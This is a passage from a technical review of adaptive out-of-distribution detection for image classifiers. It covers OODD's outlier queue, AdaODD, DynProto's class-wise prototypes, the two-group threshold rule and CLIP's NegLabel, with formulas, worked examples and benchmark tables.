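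The test of covariate shift has the same gap. Adding Gaussian noise to the ID images left the missed-outlier rate almost unchanged, at 2.17% for house numbers with the strongest noise. The greater danger is that AdaODD would reject the noisy ID images and store them as outliers, which a missed-outlier rate at a fixed threshold wouldn't show. AUTO failed on corrupted images in much this way.

None of these tests varies the contamination rate, and mixing whole datasets probably made outliers common in every mixed stream. The tests also don't include a bursty stream, a long run of ID inputs before the first outlier, or a stream that combines ID inputs with several kinds of outlier. All the tests with ID inputs in the stream use CIFAR-10, so the unfiltered ImageNet version was never tested on such a stream. Results for the "AdaODD-style" detector in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution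 Detection* don't fill these gaps, because that detector stores a fixed share of the most ID-like inputs and has no stored outliers, margin or scale.

### A bank that only grows

AdaODD never deletes an entry. An ImageNet feature of 2,048 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, so without a filter, one input per second would add roughly 0.7 gigabytes a day. Search time is less of a concern. AdaODD took 10.31 milliseconds per image on ImageNet, the same as the fixed detector, and *AdaNPC* gives a time of around 10 milliseconds for a bank of more than a million entries. Old entries are harder to deal with because they keep their full weight after the stream has changed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a limit on the bank's size or a rule for removing entries.

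*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps likely outliers in a separate, fixed-size store. Its main comparisons include RTL++ but not AdaODD, so they don't show which kind of store works better.

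## Keeping a fixed-size dictionary of likely outliers

OODD, by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, compares each input with two dictionaries of features, one for ID inputs and one for likely outliers. It doesn't change the network's weights, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

### The two dictionaries

Before deployment, OODD builds a dictionary of ID features. It takes four random crops of each training image and keeps the one with the highest softmax probability. It then selects the half of these crops with the highest probabilities in each class and stores their features. This should leave out crops that mostly show background.

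The first part of the score compares a test input's feature $z$ with its $K$-th most similar entry in the ID dictionary, $z^{\text{ID}}_{(K)}$:

$$S_{\text{in}}(x) = \cos\left(z, z^{\text{ID}}_{(K)}\right).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For features of length one, the distance between two features is $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$, so ranking by highest similarity is the same as ranking by smallest distance. Used alone, $S_{\text{in}}$ is therefore the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues with a smaller, selected bank.

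Most entries in the outlier dictionary are in a priority queue, a list sorted by $S_{\text{in}}$ with the highest value at the front. When the queue is full, a test input enters only if its $S_{\text{in}}$ is lower than that of the front entry, which it replaces. The dictionary also has a small memory bank whose entries never change. OODD compares the input with its fifth most similar entry in the whole outlier dictionary and adds the two parts:

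$$S_{\text{out}}(x) = -\cos\left(z, z^{\text{out}}_{(5)}\right), \qquad S(x) = S_{\text{in}}(x) + S_{\text{out}}(x).$$

No outliers are available at the start, so OODD fills the queue and the memory bank with substitutes. It makes them by cropping the training images again, this time keeping crops on which the network has low confidence. The queue has 128 entries for CIFAR-10, 512 for CIFAR-100 and 2,048 for ImageNet. The memory bank has 5 entries for the CIFAR datasets and 128 for ImageNet.

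### A queue of three entries

Suppose features are directions in a plane and the only ID entry points at 0°, so an input at angle $\theta$ has $S_{\text{in}} = \cos\theta$. The queue starts with three crops at 30°, 35° and 40°. For simplicity, the example omits the memory bank, and $S_{\text{out}}$ uses the second most similar entry instead of the fifth. OODD updates the queue before it computes the final score, so an input that enters the queue is its own most similar entry.

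| Arrival | $S_{\text{in}}$ | Entry replaced | Queue afterwards | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, 10° | 0.98 | None | 30°, 35°, 40° | 0.08 |
| Outlier, 80° | 0.17 | 30° (0.87) | 35°, 40°, 80° | −0.59 |
| Unusual ID, 45° | 0.71 | 35° (0.82) | 40°, 45°, 80° | −0.29 |
| Outlier, 75° | 0.26 | 40° (0.77) | 45°, 75°, 80° | −0.74 |
| Outlier, 70° | 0.34 | 45° (0.71) | 70°, 75°, 80° | −0.65 |

The unusual ID input enters the queue by mistake, but the last outlier pushes it out. If the first input arrived again, it would score 0.56 instead of 0.08, because the queue no longer contains anything close to it. A threshold chosen with the start-up crops could therefore accept a different share of ID inputs later. As with AUTO, the missed-outlier rate doesn't show this change.

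### What decides admission

As Yang and colleagues describe the method, inputs enter the queue based only on $S_{\text{in}}$, the score against the fixed ID dictionary. Similarity to stored outliers affects whether an input is classified as OOD, but not whether it enters the queue. The only part of the admission rule that changes is the cut-off, which is the highest $S_{\text{in}}$ in the queue and can only fall once the queue is full. A full queue of length $l$ therefore always contains the $l$ lowest-scoring features among the start-up crops and all inputs so far, regardless of arrival order.

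This makes OODD's mistakes less likely to spread than AdaODD's. An ID input in the queue lowers the final scores of similar ID inputs, but it doesn't make them more likely to enter. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that an "OODD-style" detector collapses in streams with few outliers. That detector admits a fixed share of every batch, scores inputs against the changing bank and evicts the oldest entries, so the results may not carry over to OODD's original rule.

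The original rule can still fill the queue with ID inputs because it keeps the lowest-scoring inputs even if none of them are outliers.

### Far and near outliers

Yang and colleagues tested OODD on OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives missed-outlier rates. Maximum logit uses the largest logit as the score, and ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature outside the main directions of the training features. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

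| Test | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbour | ViM | OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, CIFAR-10 | 41.68% | 24.27% | 25.05% | 17.44% |
| Far, CIFAR-100 | 56.73% | 53.65% | 50.74% | 24.74% |
| Far, ImageNet-200 | 34.03% | 27.27% | 27.20% | 20.89% |
| Far, ImageNet | 38.22% | 34.13% | 24.67% | 27.63% |
| Near, CIFAR-10 | 61.32% | 34.01% | 44.84% | 36.01% |
| Near, CIFAR-100 | 55.47% | 61.22% | 62.63% | 56.98% |
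| Near, ImageNet-200 | 59.76% | 60.18% | 59.19% | 53.70% |
| Near, ImageNet | 67.82% | 70.87% | 71.35% | 71.41% |

OODD detects far outliers better than nearest-neighbour distance in all four tests. The largest gain is on CIFAR-100, where the missed-outlier rate falls by more than half. The "26.0% improvement" in the abstract is the gap between OODD and ViM on CIFAR-100, in percentage points. On the full ImageNet, ViM misses fewer far outliers than OODD, although OODD has the higher AUROC (93.84% vs. 92.68%).

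On near outliers, OODD was clearly better only on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100 it missed slightly more near outliers than maximum logit did, though its AUROC was about one point higher. On ImageNet it had the highest missed-outlier rate of the four detectors, and its AUROC was 72.66%, compared with 76.46% for maximum logit.

Yang and colleagues also used known outliers to choose $K$, taking images from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR tests and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests. These images don't overlap with the test images, but Tiny ImageNet is one of the near-outlier datasets for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O is one of the far-outlier datasets for ImageNet.

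### Why the kind of outlier matters

Write $c(x)$ for the similarity between an input and its fifth most similar stored outlier, so that $S = S_{\text{in}} - c$. The gap between the scores of an ID input $x$ and an outlier $x'$ is then

$$S(x) - S(x') = \left[S_{\text{in}}(x) - S_{\text{in}}(x')\right] + \left[c(x') - c(x)\right].$$

The first bracket is the gap that the fixed score already provides, and the second is the gap that the outlier dictionary adds. This added gap is large if new outliers resemble the stored ones and ID inputs don't.

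In the three-entry example, inputs at 50° and −50° both have an $S_{\text{in}}$ of 0.64, so the fixed score can't separate them. With the final queue, the input at 50° scores −0.26 and the one at −50° scores 1.22. This order is right if the input at 50° is another outlier of the kind already seen, but wrong if the outlier is the one at −50°.

The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. House numbers look much alike, and their missed-outlier rate fell from 51.75% with nearest-neighbour distance to 9.44% with OODD. The rate fell from 53.56% to 35.75% for textures, and only from 60.70% to 50.55% for Places365, whose scenes vary widely.

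*DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector with a separate store of likely outliers for each predicted class, reports a similar pattern in a comparison on ImageNet. OODD missed 42.36% of images from SUN and 53.59% from Places, both collections of scenes. ReAct, a fixed detector that caps unusually large activations, missed 24.01% and 33.45%. OODD did better on iNaturalist's plants and animals, missing 7.13% to ReAct's 19.55%.

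The queue also stores the outliers that are already easiest to reject using $S_{\text{in}}$. They are useful only if harder outliers resemble them. *DCAC* (2026), which also keeps a store for each class, gives some reason to expect this resemblance. It reports that outliers assigned to the same class look more like one another than like the true members of that class.

Both bracketed terms in the formula tend to be small for near outliers. Their $S_{\text{in}}$ values overlap with those of unusual ID inputs, so more ID inputs get into the queue. Even a correctly stored near outlier resembles some ID inputs and lowers their scores too. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025), which applies the idea to networks of linked nodes, instead stores the likely outliers closest to the ID data and keeps a second queue for the ID inputs closest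 to the outliers. These entries provide more information about the boundary, but they are also the most likely to be in the wrong queue.

Yang and colleagues offer a theorem in support of OODD, but it doesn't explain the gains. It assumes that the share of true outliers in the dictionary exceeds a level set by two unspecified constants, and concludes that thresholding the corrected probability of being ID gives the same decisions as thresholding the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. If the decisions are the same, the correction can't have improved them. The formulas also seem to contradict the method, because when the condition holds, being close to the outlier dictionary raises an input's probability of being ID, whereas $S_{\text{out}}$ lowers its score.

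The dictionary can also supplement other scores, but the gains depend heavily on the score and dataset. On far outliers for CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC by 6.89 points for maximum logit and 7.97 for energy, compared with 11.24 for nearest-neighbour distance. On ImageNet, the gains for the two logit-based scores were only about half a point. Yang and colleagues suggest that a dictionary of features has limited benefit for scores based on logits. Scale may also matter, because $S_{\text{out}}$ lies between −1 and 1 while logits can differ by several units, so simply adding the two would let the logits dominate.

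### When outliers arrive in turn

To test drift, Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as ID data and presented Textures, Places365 and house numbers one after another, in three orders. The table gives missed-outlier rates.

| Order of arrival | Textures | Places365 | House numbers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, Places365, house numbers | 35.33% | 53.61% | 18.68% | 35.87% |
| Places365, house numbers, Textures | 45.42% | 50.60% | 17.76% | 37.93% |
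| House numbers, Textures, Places365 | 42.40% | 58.63% | 8.12% | 36.39% |
| Without OODD | 53.56% | 60.70% | 51.75% | 55.34% |

OODD improved results on every dataset in every order, lowering the mean by 17 to 19 points. But each dataset did best when it came first, with a result close to the one it gets on its own. When Places365 came third, OODD improved its result by only two points. Yang and colleagues present the larger gains for earlier datasets as a sign that the method works, but they also suggest that the queue adapts poorly once it is full.

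The admission rule is a likely cause, since entries never expire and the cut-off only falls. After a run of very low-scoring outliers, a new kind with somewhat higher scores can't enter the dictionary, however common it becomes. AdaODD, which deletes nothing, did better on textures after other outliers, but that test used a different ID dataset and had no ID inputs in the stream.

Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by using OODD's replacement rule in DynProto's stores, with SUN, Places and Textures arriving in turn. In every order they tried, replacing the oldest entry gave a higher AUROC than OODD's rule of replacing the entry with the highest score. They explain that under OODD's rule, early outliers with low scores come to dominate the store and are rarely replaced. But during a long stretch without outliers, deleting the oldest entries could remove those that would help detect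 the next burst, whereas OODD's rule would keep them.

### Start-up, queue length and rare outliers

The queue accounts for most of OODD's improvement. On ImageNet-200, a plain nearest-neighbour score missed 30.35% of far outliers, and adding an initially empty queue reduced this to 21.47%. Adding the selected ID dictionary, start-up crops and memory bank as well reduced it only slightly further, to 20.89%. A memory bank alone was worse than the plain score, missing 37.09%, possibly because crops of training images still resemble ID images and are poor examples of far outliers.

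The dictionary works better when it starts with real outliers. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues filled it with outliers from the same source as the test outliers. The table gives the missed-outlier rates for far outliers.

| ID data | Empty start | Training crops | Outliers from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.93% | 17.44% | 15.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.33% | 24.74% | 23.45% |
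| ImageNet-200 | 21.47% | 20.89% | 16.83% |
| ImageNet | 28.79% | 27.63% | 23.54% |

An operator who already had a few examples of the expected outliers could start the dictionary with them. Without such examples, starting with training crops is little better than starting empty. In DynProto's stores, it was slightly worse. Wu and colleagues found that DynProto missed 22.53% of outliers when its stores started with crops, compared with 21.10% when they started empty. They attribute the difference to ID content that remained in the crops.

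Averages over a whole test can hide poor early performance, so Yang and colleagues also tracked the first ten batches of a stream with 10,000 ID images from ImageNet-200 and 100 outliers. In the early batches, AUROC fluctuated more when the queue started empty and was most stable when it started with training crops. After a few batches, the queue's initial contents made little difference. Each batch of 512 images contains only about five outliers, so a few unusual images could cause some of the fluctuation.

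Outliers make up about 1% of that stream. Yang and colleagues don't state the share for their main tests or for the drift test. If they mixed complete standard test sets, outliers were sometimes the majority. For example, adding the 26,032 house-number test images as outliers to CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images would make 72% of the stream outliers.

The share matters because the queue's length is fixed. With the usual 2,048 entries for ImageNet-200, true outliers from the stream with 100 outliers could fill less than 5% of the queue, and the rest would have to be start-up crops and ID inputs. The test compares ways of starting the queue, so it doesn't show whether such a queue is better than none.

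Yang and colleagues varied the queue's length on ImageNet-200 and found that the results changed little except at very large sizes, where more ID inputs accumulated and detection got worse. A shorter queue would be safer when outliers are rare, but it has room for fewer kinds of outlier. Choosing a good length therefore requires a rough idea of how many outliers to expect.

### Speed

OODD is fast for a detector that searches a large bank. The table shows how long it takes to compute final scores from extracted features on two test sets.

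| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 1.20 s | 1.45 s |
| OODD | 3.98 s | 10.13 s |
| Nearest neighbour | 9.61 s | 30.17 s |
| RTL++ | 82.07 s | 103.80 s |

OODD is faster than nearest-neighbour distance because it searches half as many training features and computes cosine similarities as one matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. A fixed detector could do both, so the speed-up doesn't come from adaptation. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the ID dictionary has 25,000 entries, and a queue of 512 adds only about 2% more comparisons.

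## Clustering features into known and unknown groups

OODD compares each input with individual stored features, whereas clustering methods group similar features and represent each group by its average, or prototype. These methods classify an input as ID if it is close to the prototype of a known class, and as an outlier if it is far from all of those prototypes or closer to one made from earlier outliers.

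### Why known classes form clusters

Training raises the logit of the correct class $c$, so it tends to turn the features of all images in that class towards the class's weight vector $w_c$. If training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on the training images, the features approach a pattern known as neural collapse. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, list its four parts:

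- The features of each class shrink towards the class mean $\mu_c$.
- The class means spread out evenly around the overall mean $\mu_G$. With ten classes, the angle between any two of them, seen from $\mu_G$, approaches 96°.
- Each weight vector $w_c$ points in the same direction as $\mu_c - \mu_G$.
- The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

Therefore, $z - \mu_G$ approaches a multiple of $w_c$ for every training image of class $c$. Networks used in practice rarely collapse completely, but the tendency appears early in training. After 50 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, Liu and Qin already detected house numbers with an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for softmax.

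Fixed detectors use these clusters in two main ways. The Mahalanobis score, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives it, measures distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how training features vary around their class means, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where ID features vary little. Liu and Qin's score instead measures closeness to the weight vector of the predicted class $c$:

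$$S_{\text{weight}}(x) = \cos(w_c,\, z-\mu_G)\,\lVert w_c\rVert_2 .$$

They also add a small multiple of $\lVert z\rVert_1$, because outliers tend to have shorter features. The table gives average AUROCs on OpenOOD.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 89.83% | 81.55% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.41% | 60.38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.18% | 82.55% |
| Weight vector | 90.47% | 84.41% |
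| Weight vector and feature length | 90.46% | 88.56% |

Feature length makes no difference on CIFAR-10 but adds four points on ImageNet, where Liu and Qin found weaker ID clusters. Variation in feature length may also explain the poor Mahalanobis results. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that lengths vary strongly in many networks, which violates the score's assumption of bell-shaped clusters. Scaling features to length one consistently improved the score across 44 models.

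### When fixed clusters are enough

In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of training a ResNet-50: ordinary supervised training, contrastive training with class labels, and contrastive training without labels, which pulls together only altered copies of the same image. Both methods that used labels gave well-separated clusters on CIFAR-10. When they ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on features from the network trained contrastively with labels, about 90% of the images in a typical cluster belonged to one class. Without labels, the classes overlapped, and treating all the ID data as a single cluster worked best.

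The best detector depended on the dataset. When CIFAR-10 was the ID data and CIFAR-100 the outliers, the network trained without labels did best, using one cluster and Mahalanobis distance. When the roles were reversed, ordinary training with class clusters and cosine similarity did best, though AUROC was much lower. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suggest that 100 classes form smaller clusters that lie closer together.

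A single threshold for all clusters gave slightly better results in most cases than a separate threshold for each, although the clusters' different sizes seem to call for separate thresholds. The radius that contained 95% of a cluster's training images was almost 2.5 times as large for the widest cluster as for the narrowest. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" among the combinations they tried.

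### Adding prototypes during testing

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, let the set of prototypes grow as outliers arrive. Their method starts with one prototype $p_k$ for each known class and scores an input by its best match:

$$S(x) = \max_{k\,\in\,\text{known}} \cos(z, p_k).$$

Li and colleagues observed that these scores form two peaks, one for ID inputs and one for outliers. They therefore choose the threshold that splits recent scores into the two tightest groups:

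$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \left[\operatorname{Var}(S_i : S_i \geq \tau) + \operatorname{Var}(S_i : S_i < \tau)\right].$$

The method tries thresholds in steps of 0.01 on a running record of 512 scores. Inputs below $\tau^*$ are rejected as outliers.

To add prototypes, the method computes a second score $\tilde S(x)$, the best match among both known and new prototypes, and finds a threshold $\tilde\tau$ for it in the same way. The update rule is

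$$\text{if } \tilde S(x) < \tilde\tau, \quad \text{add } z \text{ to the new prototypes.}$$

The method checks inputs one after another, so an outlier similar to one just added doesn't create another prototype. The new prototypes are kept in a queue of at most 100, and when the queue is full, each addition replaces the oldest. This limit also removes features that no longer match the network, whose weights keep changing.

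In the following example, features are directions in a plane, and the known classes A and B have prototypes at 0° and 60°. The six scores fall into two groups, with a gap from 0.34 to 0.94. Any threshold in this gap splits the scores the same way, so we use 0.64 for both $\tau^*$ and $\tilde\tau$.

| Arrival | Best known match | Best new match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, 10° | 0.98 | None yet | Accepted |
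| ID, 50° | 0.98 | None yet | Accepted |
| ID, 80° | 0.94 | None yet | Accepted |
| Outlier, 130° | 0.34 | None yet | Rejected, becomes a prototype |
| Outlier, 140° | 0.17 | 0.98 | Rejected, no new prototype |
| Outlier, −75° | 0.26 | −0.91 | Rejected, becomes a prototype |

The new prototypes affect $S$, the score used to decide whether to accept an input, only indirectly, through training. Training pulls each input towards its closest prototype and away from the prototypes of the other known classes, but skips the half of each batch closest to the threshold. Another loss, distribution alignment, keeps the mean and spread of accepted features close to those of the training data.

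Li and colleagues tested these parts on corrupted CIFAR-10 images mixed with an equal number of outliers. Each table cell gives the share of in-distribution inputs that were both accepted and correctly classified, then the share of outliers that were rejected.

| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 60.9%, 86.4% | 52.7%, 74.2% |
| Training with known prototypes | 60.9%, 90.0% | 56.3%, 69.0% |
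| Training with known and new prototypes | 65.3%, 95.0% | 52.6%, 78.9% |
| Distribution alignment without prototypes | 78.1%, 88.0% | 70.5%, 78.7% |
| All parts | 85.0%, 87.9% | 74.1%, 84.6% |

New prototypes improved both outlier rejection and ID accuracy when the outliers were house numbers. With the more similar CIFAR-100 images, they raised outlier rejection by almost ten points but lowered ID accuracy by almost four. Distribution alignment helped ID accuracy more than the prototypes did, although the full method was better still.

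### How DynProto builds outlier prototypes

DynProto, by Wu and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and uses outlier prototypes directly in its score. It keeps a cache of up to 30 features for each class. When a test input scores low, DynProto adds its feature to the cache for the class the network predicts, replacing the oldest entry if the cache is full.

The separate caches rely on the resemblance between outliers with the same predicted class. *DCAC*, an earlier paper from the same group, partly attributes this resemblance to shared backgrounds. For instance, a network may associate a class with water and then assign that class to various unfamiliar objects photographed on water. Some of these outliers score low and are easy to detect, and DynProto uses them to find similar outliers with higher scores.

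After updating the caches, DynProto runs BIRCH, a fast clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, on each one. The average of each cluster becomes an outlier prototype. With $C$ known-class prototypes, each the average of a class's training features, and $M$ outlier prototypes, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{A}{A+KB}, \qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(z,p_i)/T}, \qquad B=\sum_{j=C+1}^{C+M} e^{\cos(z,p_j)/T}.$$

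The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the closest prototypes dominate the sums. Wu and colleagues set $K=5$ and report that values between 5 and 10 work best because they suppress the scores of outliers. But for given prototypes, ranking inputs by $S$ is the same as ranking them by $A/B$, whatever the value of $K$. So apart from rounding effects, $K$ can affect AUROC or the missed-outlier rate only by changing which inputs enter the caches.

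DynProto has no outlier prototypes at first, so a base detector selects the inputs to store during the first five batches. The base detector is maximum softmax probability for ordinary classifiers and MCM for CLIP, and it selects inputs that score below the 5th percentile of training images. After that, DynProto selects inputs by its own score, using Li and colleagues' two-group rule to set a new threshold for each batch of 512. A better base detector improves the final results because more of the inputs stored early are true outliers.

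### Benchmarks and ablations

The table gives missed-outlier rates, averaged over six outlier datasets in each row.

| ID data and network | Base detector | Best competitor | DynProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 84.04% | 26.55% | 14.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 69.92% | 37.53% | 28.52% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 56.65% | 33.70% | 21.10% |

The abstract gives the gain with CLIP as 11.60 points, but the paper's results give 12.60. Unlike OODD, DynProto also did well on near outliers. With the ResNet-50, it missed 49.50% of SSB-hard images, compared with 80.35% for OODD and 64.01% for the best competitor. It was weaker on textures, where it missed 23.46% while the best fixed detector missed 11.97%.

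Clustering contributes only a small part of this improvement. The next table compares versions of DynProto that use CLIP on ImageNet. The figure for unclustered caches combines Wu and colleagues' separate averages for far and near outliers.

| Version | Outliers missed |
|---|---|
| Base detector only | 56.65% |
| Caches, every feature its own prototype | 22.56% |
| Caches, one average per cache | 23.06% |
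| Caches with k-means | 22.37% |
| Caches with BIRCH | 21.10% |
| Caches with a mixture of bell curves | 20.19% |

Almost all of the gain came from storing features by predicted class. BIRCH lowered the missed-outlier rate from 48.12% to 44.28% for near outliers, but only from 9.78% to 9.52% for far outliers. The Gaussian mixture model did slightly better than BIRCH but took about twice as long.

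Separate caches also help when the kind of outlier changes. *DCAC* compared them with a single shared cache of the same total size on four outlier datasets presented one after another, and the separate caches had the higher AUROC throughout. Its explanation is that landscape photographs can fill a shared cache, but when caches are separate, they fill only the caches of a few scenery-related classes.

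DynProto adds little computation. CLIP processed 428.7 images per second with DynProto and 453.3 without it. DynProto also worked on chest X-rays, missing 17.66% of outliers, but those outliers were CT scans and X-rays of bones. A chest X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease would be a much harder test.

### When scores don't form two groups

Li and colleagues' threshold rule always splits the scores in two, even when all inputs are ID. Suppose ID scores follow a bell curve with variance 1. Cutting the curve in the middle gives two halves with variances of about 0.36 each, for a total of about 0.73. Cutting off only the far tail gives a total close to 1. Because the rule minimizes this total, it cuts in the middle and labels half the ID inputs as outliers.

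A few outliers don't correct this. In a batch of 512 inputs, a single outlier would have to score about ten standard deviations below the ID average for the threshold to separate it from the ID inputs. Real ID scores are often skewed, so the threshold may fall elsewhere, but the rule includes no test for whether a second group exists.

Wu and colleagues tested different shares of outliers, using ImageNet as ID data and textures as outliers, and their results fit this explanation. For the last column, they added a few images of random noise to the stream.

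| ID inputs per outlier | NegLabel (fixed) | DynProto | DynProto with noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44.43% | 67.00% | 39.00% |
| 100 | 43.80% | 29.20% | 25.42% |
| 50 | 44.10% | 15.90% | 14.03% |
| 1 | 42.10% | 5.82% | 6.12% |

At a ratio of 500 ID inputs to 1 outlier, a batch contains about one outlier. DynProto missed more outliers in this setting than its base detector, which missed 58.35% on the full textures dataset. The 500-to-1 test had only 100 outliers, so the exact difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that adaptation helped. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the caches. Their remedy uses noise images, which score so low that they form a second group and pull the threshold down, keeping more ID inputs out of the caches. This suggests that the threshold matters too.

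Li and colleagues describe their method as insensitive to the ratio of outliers to ID inputs, though they never tested fewer than one outlier for every five ID inputs. Their description holds for most of their outlier datasets. But with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the harmonic mean of ID accuracy and outlier rejection fell from 79.04% at equal numbers to 69.15% at one outlier for every five ID inputs.

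The rule can also fail when outliers are common but score so much like ID inputs that neither fitted curve corresponds mainly to outliers. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced UniEnt, also reports the same two peaks, and UniEnt's filter relies on them. With a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet-C, however, Hu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 46.86% for UniEnt and 48.45% for the unadapted network, both slightly worse than chance.

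### Known subgroups that look like new classes

A distant cluster may also be an unusual part of a known class. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) describes a cat-and-dog classifier for which white cats were a problematic rare subclass. A detector should accept white cats because they are cats. If they score low, DynProto would store them in the cat cache, where they might form a compact cluster and become an outlier prototype, so later white cats would score even lower.

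In the two-dimensional example, suppose an input of a rare kind within class A lies at −55°. Its similarity to A's prototype is 0.57, below the threshold, while its similarity to the new prototype at −75° is 0.94. Li and colleagues' method would reject this input and then train the network to move it closer to the outlier.

Neural collapse doesn't remove such subgroups. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) cites evidence that features within a class keep enough structure for clustering to recover its subclasses. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) uses clustering to find hidden subclasses of known classes, and cites other work that uses clustering to estimate whether a dataset contains new classes. A cluster's shape and position alone can't show whether it is a hidden subclass or a new class.

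Wu and colleagues confirmed that, for most classes, low-scoring outliers resemble high-scoring outliers more than they resemble ID images. But they didn't test whether rare ID images also resemble one another. If they do, clusters of rare ID images would look just as convincing as clusters of outliers.

Standard metrics can hide this harm. The missed-outlier rate allows a detector to reject 5% of ID inputs, and all of them could come from one subgroup. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) warn in *FairOD* that outlier detectors are designed to find rare cases and can therefore treat minority groups unjustly. Reporting false alarms separately for each labelled subgroup would expose the problem in those subgroups.

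Giving each known class several prototypes should help with subgroups present in the training data. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found little change in AUROC when they used more than ten clusters for CIFAR-10, but a rare subgroup would barely affect an average over all inputs. When new subgroups appear during use, *DynaSubVAE* (Behrouzi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding groups for them instead of rejecting them. This risks absorbing a truly unknown class. *PROTON* (2026), a detector for medical images, stores only test features that it confidently assigns to a known class. This prevents a rare subgroup from becoming an outlier prototype, but it also prevents the subgroup's low-confidence members from updating the class.

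### Outliers that don't cluster

Outliers may have nothing in common except that they fall outside the known classes. In Li and colleagues' method, each isolated outlier can take up one of the 100 places in the queue without helping to detect any later input. DynProto's results on CIFAR-100 with DenseNet also vary with how alike the outliers are. It missed 0.22% of house numbers, 16.81% of textures and 53.83% of the varied scenes in Places365.

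Averaging outliers can produce a misleading prototype. If two outliers lie 80° to either side of a class's prototype and a clustering algorithm merges them, their average points in exactly the same direction as that prototype. Good clustering would keep them apart, but each would then be alone in its cluster. DynProto updates its caches before it computes the final score, so an input alone in its cluster matches its own prototype perfectly. This correctly lowers the score of an isolated outlier, but it also lowers the score of an unusual ID input stored by mistake. If an isolated outlier scores too high to enter a cache, its score isn't lowered this way.

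DynProto's score also doesn't reflect an input's overall distance from the prototypes. Lowering an input's similarity to all prototypes by the same amount divides $A$ and $B$ by the same factor and leaves $S$ unchanged, much as adding a constant to every logit leaves softmax unchanged. An outlier unlike anything seen before can therefore be accepted as in-distribution if it is slightly closer to a known class than to the stored outliers. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) found in *Are all outliers alike?* that existing detectors each miss certain types of outlier, so they combine several signals. Also using the input's distance to the nearest known class would give DynProto a signal that doesn't depend on earlier outliers.

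## Learning about unknown classes with vision-language models

A clustering method can represent outliers only after some have arrived. Vision-language models, which link images with text, let a detector start with words for things outside the known classes. Adaptive detectors then use the test stream to improve on those words.

### Scoring an image against words

Most of this work uses CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on hundreds of millions of captioned images. The image encoder turns a photograph into a feature $z$, and the text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a feature $t$ in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with one phrase per class and chooses the class with the highest cosine similarity, so it needs the class names but no further training images. An outlier here is an image of anything not on the list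 of class names, even if CLIP's training data contained thousands of similar images.

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegLabel, a fixed detector that adds 10,000 negative labels to the list of class names. Negative labels are words that should match outliers better than they match ID images. NegLabel chooses these from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large English lexical database, by keeping the words least similar to the class names. It measures a word's distance from the class names by the 5th percentile instead of the minimum, so that one unusual class name can't exclude an otherwise useful word.

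Let $t_1,\dots,t_K$ be the features of the class names and $n_1,\dots,n_M$ those of the negative labels. The score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(z,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(z,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(z,n_j)/\tau}}.$$

This is the total probability that a softmax over all the labels gives to the known classes. Because the score adds up these probabilities, confusing two known classes, such as husky and malamute, doesn't lower it. The temperature $\tau$ is small, usually 0.01, because CLIP's similarities differ little. Jiang and colleagues give typical values of 0.3 for a matching image and phrase and 0.1 for a mismatched pair. At a temperature of 0.01, if an image has a similarity of 0.22 to the closest class name and 0.26 to one negative label, and the other labels contribute negligibly, its score is $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 0.02.

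On ImageNet, NegLabel missed an average of 25.40% of outliers across four very different outlier datasets, compared with about 43% for MCM, which uses only the class names. NegLabel missed 1.91% of iNaturalist's plants and animals but 43.56% of textures, with scenes from SUN and Places in between, so a list chosen in advance suits some outliers much better than others.

### Adapting the negative examples

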